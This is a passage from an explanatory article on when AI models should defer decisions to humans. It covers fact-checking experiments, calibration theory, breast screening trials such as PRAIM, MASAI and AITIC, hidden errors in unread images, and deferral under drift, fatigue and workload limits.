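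The DeepMind model was more accurate on its task than GPT-5-mini was on the mixed questions, yet people improved its accuracy by more, so high model accuracy does not by itself rule out a gain. People were only 7 points less accurate than the model in fact verification, compared with 19 in the newer study. Accuracy on Xu and colleagues' own search questions rose by a similar amount, from 86.7% to 88.3%, but that is a difference of 3 questions out of 180.

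### Advantages that a deferral rule cannot see

People are most likely to keep an advantage over a strong model when they have information it lacks. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that this advantage is hard for a deferral rule to use.

A deferral rule can be treated as sorting cases into groups and estimating the human's accuracy in each. A rule with correct estimates provably makes the fewest possible team errors exactly when its groups separate the cases where the human is better from those where the model is. If the human uses information unavailable to the rule, the rule can use only the human's average accuracy over everything the human might know.

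Suppose the rule treats 100 of the clinic's photographs the same, but the grader knows the medical history of 30 of the patients.

| | Photographs | Model right | Grader right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader knows the history | 30 | 24 | 28 |
| Grader has only the photograph | 70 | 56 | 49 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 77 |

Because the grader is less accurate on average, the rule defers nothing and the team gets 80 right. If the rule deferred only the 30 photographs with a known history, the grader would get 28 of them right and the model would get 56 of the rest right, for a total of 84. A note of which patients the grader knows would be enough for the rule to separate the two groups, even without the history itself.

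A strong model can defer to a person without a trained rule when it can see that the person has the advantage. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having GPT-5.6 Sol share a maze with a person and choose which of them should move. Sol gave the person the first move in 82.5% of the games where the person's route to the target was shorter, and never when the routes were equal or its own was shorter. But Sol could see the whole map, the maze was a toy task, and the four human players co-wrote the paper.

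#### Asking the human first

Another way to use hidden information is to combine the human's answer with the model's probabilities. One method that Nalisnick and colleagues analyse takes the model's probability for each possible answer and multiplies it by how often the human would respond as they did if that answer were right. Suppose the model gives an eye photograph a 70% probability of disease and the grader says "no disease", which they say for 20% of diseased eyes and 90% of healthy ones. The products are 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for disease and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for no disease. Dividing the first by their sum, 0.41, gives a combined probability of disease of 34%.

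Combining the grader's and the model's judgments this way uses whatever the grader knows, but the grader has to judge every photograph. It also double-counts any signs in the photograph that both rely on. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the combined probabilities are then wrong even if the model is perfect.

They tested the method on 28,997 classifications of everyday images by 145 people, using an older image model whose calibration they could vary. The people and the model saw the same images, and the best-calibrated version of the model never produced the best combination. In a test that used photographs of skin lesions and simulated the humans, the best-calibrated version did produce the best combination when the simulated human saw only the patient's age, sex and the location of the lesion. This fits their theory that improving the model reliably improves such a combination only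 if the human has separate information. The experiments tested only combination, so the result about deferral rests on the proof.

### Why the gains are so small

There may be no cases left on which people are better. The re-estimate with Sol comes closest to showing this, at least for lay people checking public facts. It still assigns them 13.9% of statements, but Agarwal and colleagues inferred their advantage on these, about 3 points, from data on an older model. That inference has problems, so the real advantage could be zero.

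The rule may instead be unable to find the cases that exist. Xu and colleagues' study offers some evidence of this. Confidence was uninformative on the deception tasks, and a simple feature of the search questions might have worked better. Lucky guesses make it impossible to say how much of the 8.9% a better rule could recover.

Another possible explanation is that the participants had too little to contribute. Neither the fact-checkers nor the raters were experts, and almost everything they used was available to a model with web access. The results of both studies fit this explanation, but neither study tests it. Unlike someone checking a sentence from Wikipedia, a radiologist who has examined the patient may know things the model does not.

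The first explanation is the best supported for lay people working with public information, and it is a reasonable basis for automating such work with a model as strong as Sol. The question is open for experts, because a small gain from amateurs is weak evidence of how much specialists with their own sources could add.

### A test with experts and current models

A test that separates the explanations needs cases whose right answers come from later evidence, such as a biopsy, and which no model could have seen in training. A leading 2026 model would judge each case. Several specialists would judge the same cases independently, without seeing the model's output, once with only the information given to the model and once with everything they would normally have. The researchers would fit a deferral rule on half the cases and test it on the other half.

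Having several specialists per case helps remove the effect of luck. If one specialist corrects the model on a certain kind of case, the others should tend to do so too. An ideal rule based on one person's answers would count every lucky guess as an advantage.

| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Specialists beat the model on no kind of case, even with all their information | No cases are left |
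| Specialists consistently beat it on some kinds of case, but the rule gains nothing | The rule cannot find them |
| The rule gains when specialists have only the model's information | Earlier participants lacked expertise |
| The rule gains only when specialists have their usual information | Earlier participants lacked private information |

The test would have to be large. Suppose the rule corrects the model on 2% of cases and replaces a right answer with a wrong one on 1%, for a net gain of 1 point. Detecting that gain with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would require about 2,350 test cases. A gain of 0.4 points, like the one estimated for Sol, would need several times as many.

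## What trials and routine use in medical screening show

Simulations such as CoDoC's suggest that a model could take over reading many mammograms without detecting fewer cancers. The best evidence on whether this holds for real patients comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, ranks breast screening and colonoscopy as having the strongest evidence of benefit among tasks that depend on reading images.

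In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. In Germany, if either finds it suspicious, they discuss it at a consensus conference, and if the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. Researchers report cancers found per 1,000 women, the share of women recalled, and the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. Overall accuracy is a poor measure because fewer than 1 in 100 women screened has a cancer, so a programme that cleared everyone would be right more than 99% of the time.

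### Which uses of a model are deferral

Discussions of AI in breast screening often group together four uses of a model that leave different people in charge of a low-risk image.

| What the model does | Who decides a low-risk image | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Clears low-risk images | The model | AITIC (Spain) |
| Sends low-risk images to one radiologist instead of two | One radiologist | MASAI (Sweden) |
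| Tags images as normal or marks suspicious areas | The usual radiologists | PRAIM (Germany), MASAI |
| Alerts a radiologist who has dismissed a suspicious image | The usual radiologists | PRAIM |

Only the first is deferral in the strict sense, because it alone lets the model's answer stand without a human decision. It uses the band of scores described earlier, but without an upper threshold. The model can clear a woman but cannot recall her, so every image above the lower threshold goes to a radiologist.

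In the second use, the model determines how much human attention an image gets, but a person still judges every image. In the other two, the model gives advice. The alert is selective advice, because it appears only after the radiologist has reached a judgement, and only if the model disagrees with it.

A model can also act as a reader. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus a model found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) added a model to the two usual readers so that it could send further cases for review. A radiologist read every image in both studies, so neither tests deferral.

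### The gain on stored mammograms

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a design they call decision referral. A model scores each mammogram. The simulation counts images that score below a lower threshold as normal and images that score above an upper threshold as suspicious. For images in between, it uses the decision a radiologist had made in routine screening. Vara, the German company that makes the software, funded the work.

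Leibig and colleagues' main test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. They weighted the cases to match the real mix of women screened.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The model was worse than the radiologist on both measures, but the combination was better than either alone and removed 63% of the images from the radiologist's workload. The model could contribute because it ranked cases better when its scores were extreme, with an AUROC of 0.982 on those cases and 0.951 on all cases.

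Clearing an image below the lower threshold can remove a false alarm or miss a cancer, but it can't find a cancer that the radiologist would have missed. All of the gain in sensitivity therefore came from the upper threshold. Reducing the upper threshold while keeping the lower one fixed raised sensitivity from 88.4% to 92.1% and lowered specificity from 95.0% to 92.1%.

The simulation had two important limitations. It assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer from the model. It also included only cancers that the original double reading had found, so it left out interval cancers and gave the model no credit for detecting cancers that both radiologists had missed.

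### Tags and alerts in German screening

The PRAIM study tested a later version of the same system in Germany's national programme. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

The software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. Radiologists could see the tag in their worklist but still had to read those images. For the most suspicious 1.5% of examinations, the software showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, but only after a radiologist had called the image normal. An examination was counted in the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists had used the software.

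After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 3.74% and 3.83%.

#### What radiologists did with the system's answers

Radiologists rejected slightly more than half of the 2,233 alerts the software showed them, whereas the simulation had assumed they would accept every answer. The 1,077 alerts they accepted led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about an eighth of all the cancers in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues count these 204 as cancers that screening would otherwise have missed. That may be an overestimate, because the other radiologist might have flagged some of them.

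Radiologists also overruled some "normal" tags, sending 8,032 of the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group to a consensus conference. This led to 1,905 recalls, which found 20 cancers. There were about 95 recalls for each cancer found, compared with about 6 among the other examinations.

Reading a tagged examination took 39 seconds on average. If two radiologists each spent that long on every one, they would need about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours for each of those 20 cancers, not counting any conference or further test.

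Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged images. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer images to read, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group and recalls 15% lower. This calculation simulates deferral using data from real use of a system that advised radiologists. It assumes that radiologists would treat the remaining images as they did when reading all of them.

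#### How far to trust the comparison

PRAIM was not randomized. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. Some used it for the images tagged normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, for practical reasons such as the AI software's initial lack of a zoom function. This moved suspicious cases into the control group, so the researchers had to replace their planned analysis.

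The new analysis gave most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, based on the pair of radiologists and the tag. This weighting changed the results a lot. Without it, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without AI, and the recall rate was 4.45% with AI and 3.84% without. The finding that recalls did not rise with AI therefore depends on the weighting.

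The researchers checked the method by estimating the effect of a sham intervention, which should be zero. The estimate was 0.8%, but its interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check cannot rule out a bias more than half as large as the reported gain.

It is also uncertain how much the extra detection helps patients. Of the increase of one cancer per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not invaded the surrounding tissue and in some cases never would. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant. Eisemann and colleagues left interval cancers to be assessed after two to three years of follow-up.

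### One radiologist instead of two

The MASAI trial gives the most reliable comparison because it assigned women at random. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results for about 106,000 Swedish women screened between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

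| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled (first 80,033 participants) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also needed 44% less reading. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates and reports that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

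The main outcome was interval cancers. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading did not increase them by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced fewer missed cancers, based on 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

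The gain in sensitivity was significant. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it also rises when screening finds cancers that would never have caused illness. In the AI group, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Most of the extra cancers therefore would not have appeared before the next round. Some would presumably have appeared at that round or later, and finding them early may help, but others may never have caused illness. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, told AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team plans to study the next screening round, which should help to distinguish cancers found early from those that would never have caused illness.

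MASAI removed the second radiologist from some readings and also showed radiologists the model's marks and scores. Removing a reader saves time but takes away a chance to notice a cancer, so the extra detection probably came from the marks and scores. The trial is good evidence that a model can direct human attention to where it is most useful, but only indirect evidence about deferral, because a radiologist examined even the images with a score of 1.

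Results also improved in routine use. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that with AI, detection in Denmark's national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and the amount of reading fell by a third. The comparison was not randomized, so other changes in the programme may explain part of the improvement.

### Images that no radiologist reads

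The AITIC trial, which Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, tested a strategy in which AI decided some cases alone and deferred the rest to radiologists. It took place in the screening programme of Córdoba, Spain. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the design. Of 31,301 women, 17,333 had ordinary digital mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis, which produces a three-dimensional image of the breast. The AI system Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. The AI strategy classified examinations scoring 1 to 7 as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the others with AI support.

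Every examination also went through standard double reading without AI, so no woman was at risk from an unread image. The researchers could also compare both strategies on the same examinations.

| | AI strategy | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by radiologists | 11,384 | 31,301 |
| Cancers found | 228 | 198 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Women recalled | 5.5% | 4.8% |
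| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI strategy found 15% more cancers with 64% less reading, but it also recalled 15% more women. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, describes the recall rate as non-inferior. OncoDaily reports that it failed the non-inferiority test, and that the trial allowed a relative increase of only 5%. If that limit is correct, OncoDaily must be right about the result.

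#### What deferral contributed

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Only standard reading found 24 of them, and only the AI strategy found 54. Of the 24 that the AI strategy missed, the model had cleared 11, and the radiologists had seen the other 13 but not acted on them.

If radiologists had read only the images that the model did not clear, without AI support, and had found the same cancers in them as standard reading did, they would have found 198 − 11 = 187 cancers, about 6% fewer than standard reading. With AI support, they missed 13 of those 187 but found 54 that standard reading had missed in the same images. The extra cancers therefore came from the reading of the deferred images, although deferral did save time.

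The AI support may not be the only reason for the improved detection. About 2.1% of the images that radiologists read under the AI strategy had a known cancer, compared with 0.8% of all the images. People tend to find more of what they are looking for when it is less rare (the prevalence effect described earlier). They may also become more willing to call something suspicious, which would fit the higher recall rate. AITIC cannot separate these effects from that of the AI support, because no group read the same selection of images without it.

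The AITIC trial also casts doubt on one part of the German calculation, the estimate that recalls would fall by 15% if nobody read the tagged images. Recalls rose in AITIC even though women whose images the model cleared could not be recalled. The readers in Córdoba had AI support while they were reading, whereas the German system provided it only after readers had made a first judgement. That might explain some of the difference, but the programmes also differed in many other ways.

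With ordinary mammograms, cancer detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. Neither changed much with tomosynthesis, although the amount of reading fell by about the same proportion as with ordinary mammograms.

### How low a risk justifies having no reader

Ahsen, Ayvaci and Mookerjee (2023), in *When Machines Will Take Over*, work out when it pays a hospital to let a model clear a mammogram. If the model clears the image, the hospital risks paying for a missed cancer. If a radiologist reads it, the hospital pays for the reading and for follow-up tests, including those for false alarms, but is less likely to miss a cancer. Clearing costs less when

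odds of cancer < (R + f × F) / (s × (L − F) − R)

Here R is the cost of a reading, F the cost of follow-up tests, and L the expected cost of legal liability for a missed cancer. The radiologist finds a share s of cancers and recalls a share f of healthy women.

The paper puts US costs at about $167 for a reading, $1,224 or more for follow-up and $756,000 for an average settlement. It also cites a study in which radiologists found 73% of cancers and recalled 4% of healthy women. The hospital should clear images with a cancer risk below about 0.4 per 1,000 if every missed cancer led to a settlement, or below about 4 per 1,000 if only one in ten did.

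The next table gives the number of cancers radiologists found among images that a model had cleared or tagged as normal. The image counts for AITIC are approximate because they are calculated from the reduction in reading for each type of image.

| Images | Cleared or tagged normal | Cancers found by radiologists | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, AI group | 154,891 | 20 | 0.13 |
| PRAIM, control group | 107,164 | 25 | 0.23 |
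| AITIC, ordinary mammograms | 10,760 | 2 | 0.19 |
| AITIC, tomosynthesis | 9,150 | 9 | 0.98 |

For ordinary mammograms, these rates are below even the stricter limit. The rate for tomosynthesis is about five times as high and exceeds that limit. Eleven cancers are too few for a precise comparison, but a threshold that suits one kind of image may not suit the other.

The limit applies to the riskiest image the model clears, but these rates are averages over all cleared images, so some will carry a higher risk. The formula also assumes that the radiologist's errors are unrelated to the model's. If radiologists tend to miss the same faint cancers, reading the low-risk images is worth less than the formula implies, and the limit should be higher. More fundamentally, legal liability is a poor measure of the harm to a woman whose cancer goes untreated. A public programme would want to replace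 L with its own estimate of that harm.

### Errors on images that nobody checks

Researchers know about the cancers in the last table only because radiologists read the images. If a programme stops having radiologists read them, the recorded count of such errors immediately falls to zero, whether or not the model still makes them. Researchers call this the verification problem. It affects any routing design in which the right answer is found only when someone looks for it. The clinic that defers 200 photographs to its grader, for example, would not know how many of the other 800 the model got wrong.

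A model can look better than it is when tested on past mammograms, because most of the known cancers are ones that radiologists were able to see. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one program. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, the older version did so in 45.0% of cases and the newer one in 44.5%. A developer who tested only on cancers found at screening would have seen an improvement that did not extend to interval cancers. Some interval cancers are invisible at the time of screening, so no model could be expected to flag all of them.

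The choice of cases also strongly affects human scores. In the simulation by Leibig and colleagues, which left out interval cancers, a single radiologist had a sensitivity of 87.2%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 evaluation of Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms, followed women for 39 months. With that follow-up, the first reader's sensitivity was 43.7% and the model's was 54.1%.

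ScreenPoint Medical's summary of AITIC, *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), compares 11 cancers missed with its own program to 54 missed without it. This is misleading because the 11 are only those that the model cleared, and the AI strategy missed 24 of the known cancers in total. The fair comparison is 24 with 54. Neither figure includes cancers that both strategies missed, which the trial could not count. An interval cancer would have been a miss for both, because the same women went through both strategies and either could lead to a recall.

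#### Ways to find the hidden errors

A programme can have radiologists read every image for a trial period, as in AITIC. This measures the AI's errors quickly, but it saves no reading time during the trial and finds only the errors that radiologists can see. In MASAI, double reading without AI had a sensitivity of 73.8%, so two readers missed about a quarter of the cancers that came to light within two years. The true number of cancers among AITIC's cleared images is therefore probably higher than 11.

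Radiologists might look less carefully at an image if they can see that the model has tagged it "normal". In PRAIM, they found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 images tagged normal in the AI group, compared with 0.23 in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tags may work partly through automation bias. But the difference rests on only 45 cancers and isn't adjusted for which radiologists read which images. A programme that wants an independent check should still hide the tag, since doing so is easy.

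Checking a random sample takes less work but reveals little about errors this rare. At the rate in PRAIM's control group, a sample of 1,000 cleared images would contain no detectable cancer about 79% of the time. A better sample would include more images with scores just below the threshold, where errors should be most common, and would weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

Follow-up can reveal cancers that no reader saw, but it takes two years or more, and comparing interval cancer rates between groups of women is an insensitive test. In PRAIM's control group, the 25 cancers in tagged images amount to 0.12 per 1,000 women screened. If a programme left such images unread and all those cancers became interval cancers, MASAI's control rate of 1.76 per 1,000 would rise by about 7%. Detecting that increase with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take nearly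 2 million women per group, whereas MASAI had about 53,000 per group.

It is more efficient to trace each interval cancer back to its screening image and record whether the model had cleared it. This requires the programme to keep the model's scores and link them to a cancer registry. To estimate how many of the cancers a reader would have caught, radiologists can then re-examine those images mixed with normal ones, so that they don't know which women developed cancer. Lång's team is reviewing MASAI's interval cancers to see which were visible in retrospect.

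PRAIM's radiologists rejected alerts for 1,156 women, and nobody yet knows how many of these women had cancer. If few did, the radiologists were right to filter the alerts, but if many did, accepting every alert, as the simulation assumed they would, would have been better for the women despite the extra false alarms.

### Separate roles for radiologists and models

In a 2025 editorial, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard University and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argued that radiologists and models should do different parts of the work. Their reason is that radiologists don't know when to trust a model's advice, so they sometimes follow wrong suggestions and sometimes ignore right ones. The experiment with 227 radiologists found much the same. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the society that published the editorial, describes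 three arrangements:

- The model works first, for example by gathering the relevant parts of a patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- The radiologist interprets the images first, and the model then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- Each case goes to the model, to a radiologist or to both, depending on how complex and how clear it is.

The third, which they call case allocation, routes cases and adds advice on some of the deferred ones. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that he considers it the most promising. One of the editorial's examples is a screening system that clears normal images and passes only the abnormal ones to a radiologist. AITIC tested a similar strategy.

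The screening results support the proposal on low-risk images. In PRAIM, human readers found 20 cancers and raised 1,885 false alarms among the images the model had tagged as normal. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, argues in Knowable Magazine that radiologists should stay involved because they will catch some of what a model misses. Radiologists did so in PRAIM, but rarely when the model was confident that an image was normal.

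The results support the proposal less well on the remaining images. Combining AI advice with radiologists' own reading raised detection in three countries, which should not have happened if the advice mostly confused them. In PRAIM, radiologists found 204 cancers after accepting alerts. In AITIC, by the earlier calculation, a strict separation of roles with no AI support for the radiologists would have found fewer cancers than standard double reading. Rajpurkar and Topol's third arrangement can accommodate this, since they allow for cases that the model and the radiologist handle together. But their general case against assistance is weaker in breast screening than in the studies they had in mind.

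This also differs from the fact-checking experiment, where showing people the model's probability added almost nothing to routing. A likely reason is that a radiologist who has overlooked a small lesion can look again once an alert marks the place, and can judge the lesion directly instead of deciding how much to trust a number. A fact-checker who sees "57% true" learns little that helps to judge the statement. The alert probably also helps because it comes after the radiologist has formed an independent opinion. None of the trials tested these explanations.

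Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes in real clinics. For breast screening, the most useful pilot would independently vary whether radiologists read the low-risk images and whether they have AI support on the others. AITIC changed both together, while in MASAI and PRAIM at least one radiologist read every image. Such a pilot would need regulatory approval first. In March 2026, ScreenPoint Medical said that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covered using Transpara without a radiologist.

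## Whether a rule set on past cases holds when conditions change

A deferral rule depends on the cases, people and working hours behind the data used to fit it, and any of these can change. A screening programme that clears images below a fixed score, as the AI strategy in AITIC did, may still use the same cut-off years later, when it has new scanners, new radiologists and more women to screen.

### New kinds of case

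Suppose the clinic replaces its camera. The model still keeps 800 of every 1,000 photographs, but it now gets 720 of them right instead of 770. If the grader still gets 150 of the 200 deferred photographs right, the team's total falls from 920 to 870. The threshold hasn't changed, but the model now makes more errors at a given level of confidence. The grader still receives the same number of photographs, so the team can't detect the problem from the grader's workload.

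Learned rules also estimate how well the human will do, and this estimate can be wrong for unfamiliar cases too. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should therefore switch between deferral rules when its uncertainty rises. Pearson's thesis of the same title (2024) describes two methods for fraud detection that estimate how common similar cases were in the training data.

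As cases become less familiar, the fading method moves the model's confidence towards 50% and the estimate of an analyst's accuracy towards that analyst's average. Suppose the model gives a 95% probability that an application for a bank account is honest, and the rule predicts that an analyst whose average accuracy is 85% has a 70% chance of being right about it. If the application is familiar, the model decides. If its familiarity is only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the method lowers the model's confidence to 57% and raises the estimate of the analyst's accuracy to 84%, so the analyst decides.

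The switching method instead uses a cut-off to send applications that resemble neither past frauds nor past honest applications straight to a person. An ordinary learned rule divides the others between people and the model.

Pearson tested both on a synthetic dataset of a million applications, modelled on real ones. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and the deferral rules divided these alerts between a second model and five simulated analysts. To imitate changed conditions, Pearson added noise to a fifth of the test alerts. The table gives the weighted total of errors per 100 alerts when the analysts took 40% of them. A missed fraud counts as 1, and a wrongly rejected application counts as 0.056.

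| Noise | Switching | Fading | Ordinary learned rule | Unfamiliar cases to people, the rest to the model | Random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
| Medium | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 6.04 |
| High | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

With high noise, the ordinary learned rule was hardly better than random deferral, and switching cost 18% less than the learned rule. Switching probably did best at this noise level because heavily altered applications are easy to recognize as unfamiliar. When Pearson altered only the numerical entries, switching made almost no difference (5.06 against 5.07).

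The best argument for switching comes from a wider set of 500 scenarios. In about 94% of the scenarios with milder noise and plenty of analyst time, the ordinary learned rule beat the rule that sends unfamiliar cases to people. It lost in about 78% of the scenarios with medium or high noise.

The analysts were simulated, so the experiment can't show how well real ones would handle unfamiliar applications. Both methods look for unusual cases, so neither would detect fraudsters who learn to imitate honest customers. The alert model's performance changed even without added noise. At the same threshold, it caught 58.5% of frauds in the validation month but only 50.9% over the deployment period, while its false alarm rate fell from 5% to 4.2%.

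Fang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, estimate the uncertainty of the deferral rule. Their rule can return "defer", "keep" or both, and "both" means it is uncertain whether the human or the model is more likely to be right. In a 2024 workshop version, they tested two ways to use this uncertainty on CIFAR-10 images, abstention and consensus between the human and the model, and reported improvements over the usual method. A clinic could send photographs marked "both" to another grader. However, the guarantee of conformal prediction doesn't hold when cases change, so the method protects better against a badly fitted rule than against a change such as a new camera.

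### People who tire or change

A grader's accuracy can change during a single day, but the deferral rule needs to change only if this affects whether the grader or the model is more accurate. Suppose the clinic has 100 photographs with laser scars, half of them in the morning and half late in the afternoon. The model gets 85% right at any hour, while the grader gets 95% right in the morning and 79% in the afternoon. If the clinic always defers these photographs to the grader, it can expect 47.5 + 39.5 = 87 right answers. If it defers only the morning ones and uses the model for the rest, it can expect 47.5 + 42.5 = 90. But if the grader's accuracy fell only to 88% in the afternoon, the clinic should keep deferring all day, because the grader would still be more accurate than the model.

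*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) changes the comparison rule so that the human's probability of being right depends on time. The network takes as input each case, its position in the session, and whether the human was right on the most recent deferred case with a known outcome.

They took accuracy curves from three people who had each labelled 200 CIFAR-10 images, then simulated experts who followed those curves.

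| Pattern in the person's accuracy | Ordinary learned rule | Time-aware rule | Time-aware rule without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, then a sharp fall | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| A temporary lapse | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| A rise, then a gradual decline | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

When the researchers replayed the three people's real answers, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

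These gains depended on knowing the pattern in advance. The rule did almost as well without any feedback, because it had learned each person's curve in training, and the replayed answers came from the same sessions as the curves. A clinic would instead have to predict a grader's future performance. Feedback helped more when the simulated person departed from the expected pattern, but even then it added at most about 0.6 points in the main test, which temporarily lowered the person's accuracy by up to 15 points.

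Large changes were also rare. Only 18 of the 2,571 people who labelled the images became more than 10 points less accurate in the second half of their session. Fatigue may matter more in radiology. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues' own radiology test is less persuasive. They took the shape of the drift from 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, which became less like the supervisors' final versions as the day went on, and rescaled it to the range of accuracy in a group of individual radiologists. The rescaled drift was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they amplified it until the simulated expert's accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%. The time-aware rule then raised the average AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836. They call this a stress test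 rather than an estimate of how real radiologists perform.

#### When deferral causes the fatigue

In the previous method, a person's accuracy depends on clock time. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, make it depend on how many cases the person has already decided. Each deferral then affects later ones, so the rule has to account for the possible benefit of saving the person's attention for a harder case.

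The simulated experts become more accurate as they warm up, then less accurate as they tire. In one example curve for a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after 5 deferred cases, falls to 85% by about the 38th, and then approaches 70%. The rule decides whether to defer based on the current case and the number of earlier deferrals. Training rewards correct answers and penalizes deferring too many or too few cases, which keeps the deferral rate close to a chosen target.

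The method was more accurate than four earlier ones at every coverage level on four image datasets. It also worked for simulated experts with fatigue patterns it hadn't been trained on. But the simulation made fatigue unusually important. On one dataset, the model was right on 65% of images, while the experts' accuracy peaked between 80% and 100% and fell towards 40% to 50%, so which of them was more accurate was almost certain to change during a long session. The experts' errors also didn't depend on how hard an image was, although real fatigue may do most harm on difficult cases.

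### More deferrals than people can handle

Besides causing fatigue, deferring too many cases can leave people without enough time to review them. Suppose the clinic takes 100 photographs an hour for ten hours and defers 20 of them each hour, but the grader can read only 10 an hour. The backlog grows by 10 photographs an hour and reaches 100 by the end of the day.

Suppose also that the 200 deferred photographs differ in how much the grader can add:

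| | Photographs | Model right | Grader right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident | 100 | 55 | 73 |
| Next least confident | 100 | 75 | 77 |

If patients need an answer the same day, the clinic can use the model's answer for the photographs the grader doesn't reach, ask the grader to work faster, or defer fewer photographs.

| What the clinic does | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Defers 200, with enough time for all | 920 |
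| Defers 200, and the grader reads the first 100 to arrive | 910 |
| Defers 200, and the grader hurries and gets 62% right | 894 |
| Defers only the 100 least confident | 918 |

With the shorter list, the grader spends the available time on photographs where it adds 18 right answers per 100, but with the longer list, the grader spends half of that time on photographs where it adds only 2 per 100. Hurrying makes the team less accurate than the model alone, which gets 900 right.

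When several people share the work, a designer can assign cases in batches, giving each person no more than they can handle and choosing the assignment expected to produce the most correct answers. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) tested deferral under such limits with nine simulated fraud analysts and reported better results than its baselines. But batching doesn't solve the problem of cases that arrive one at a time.

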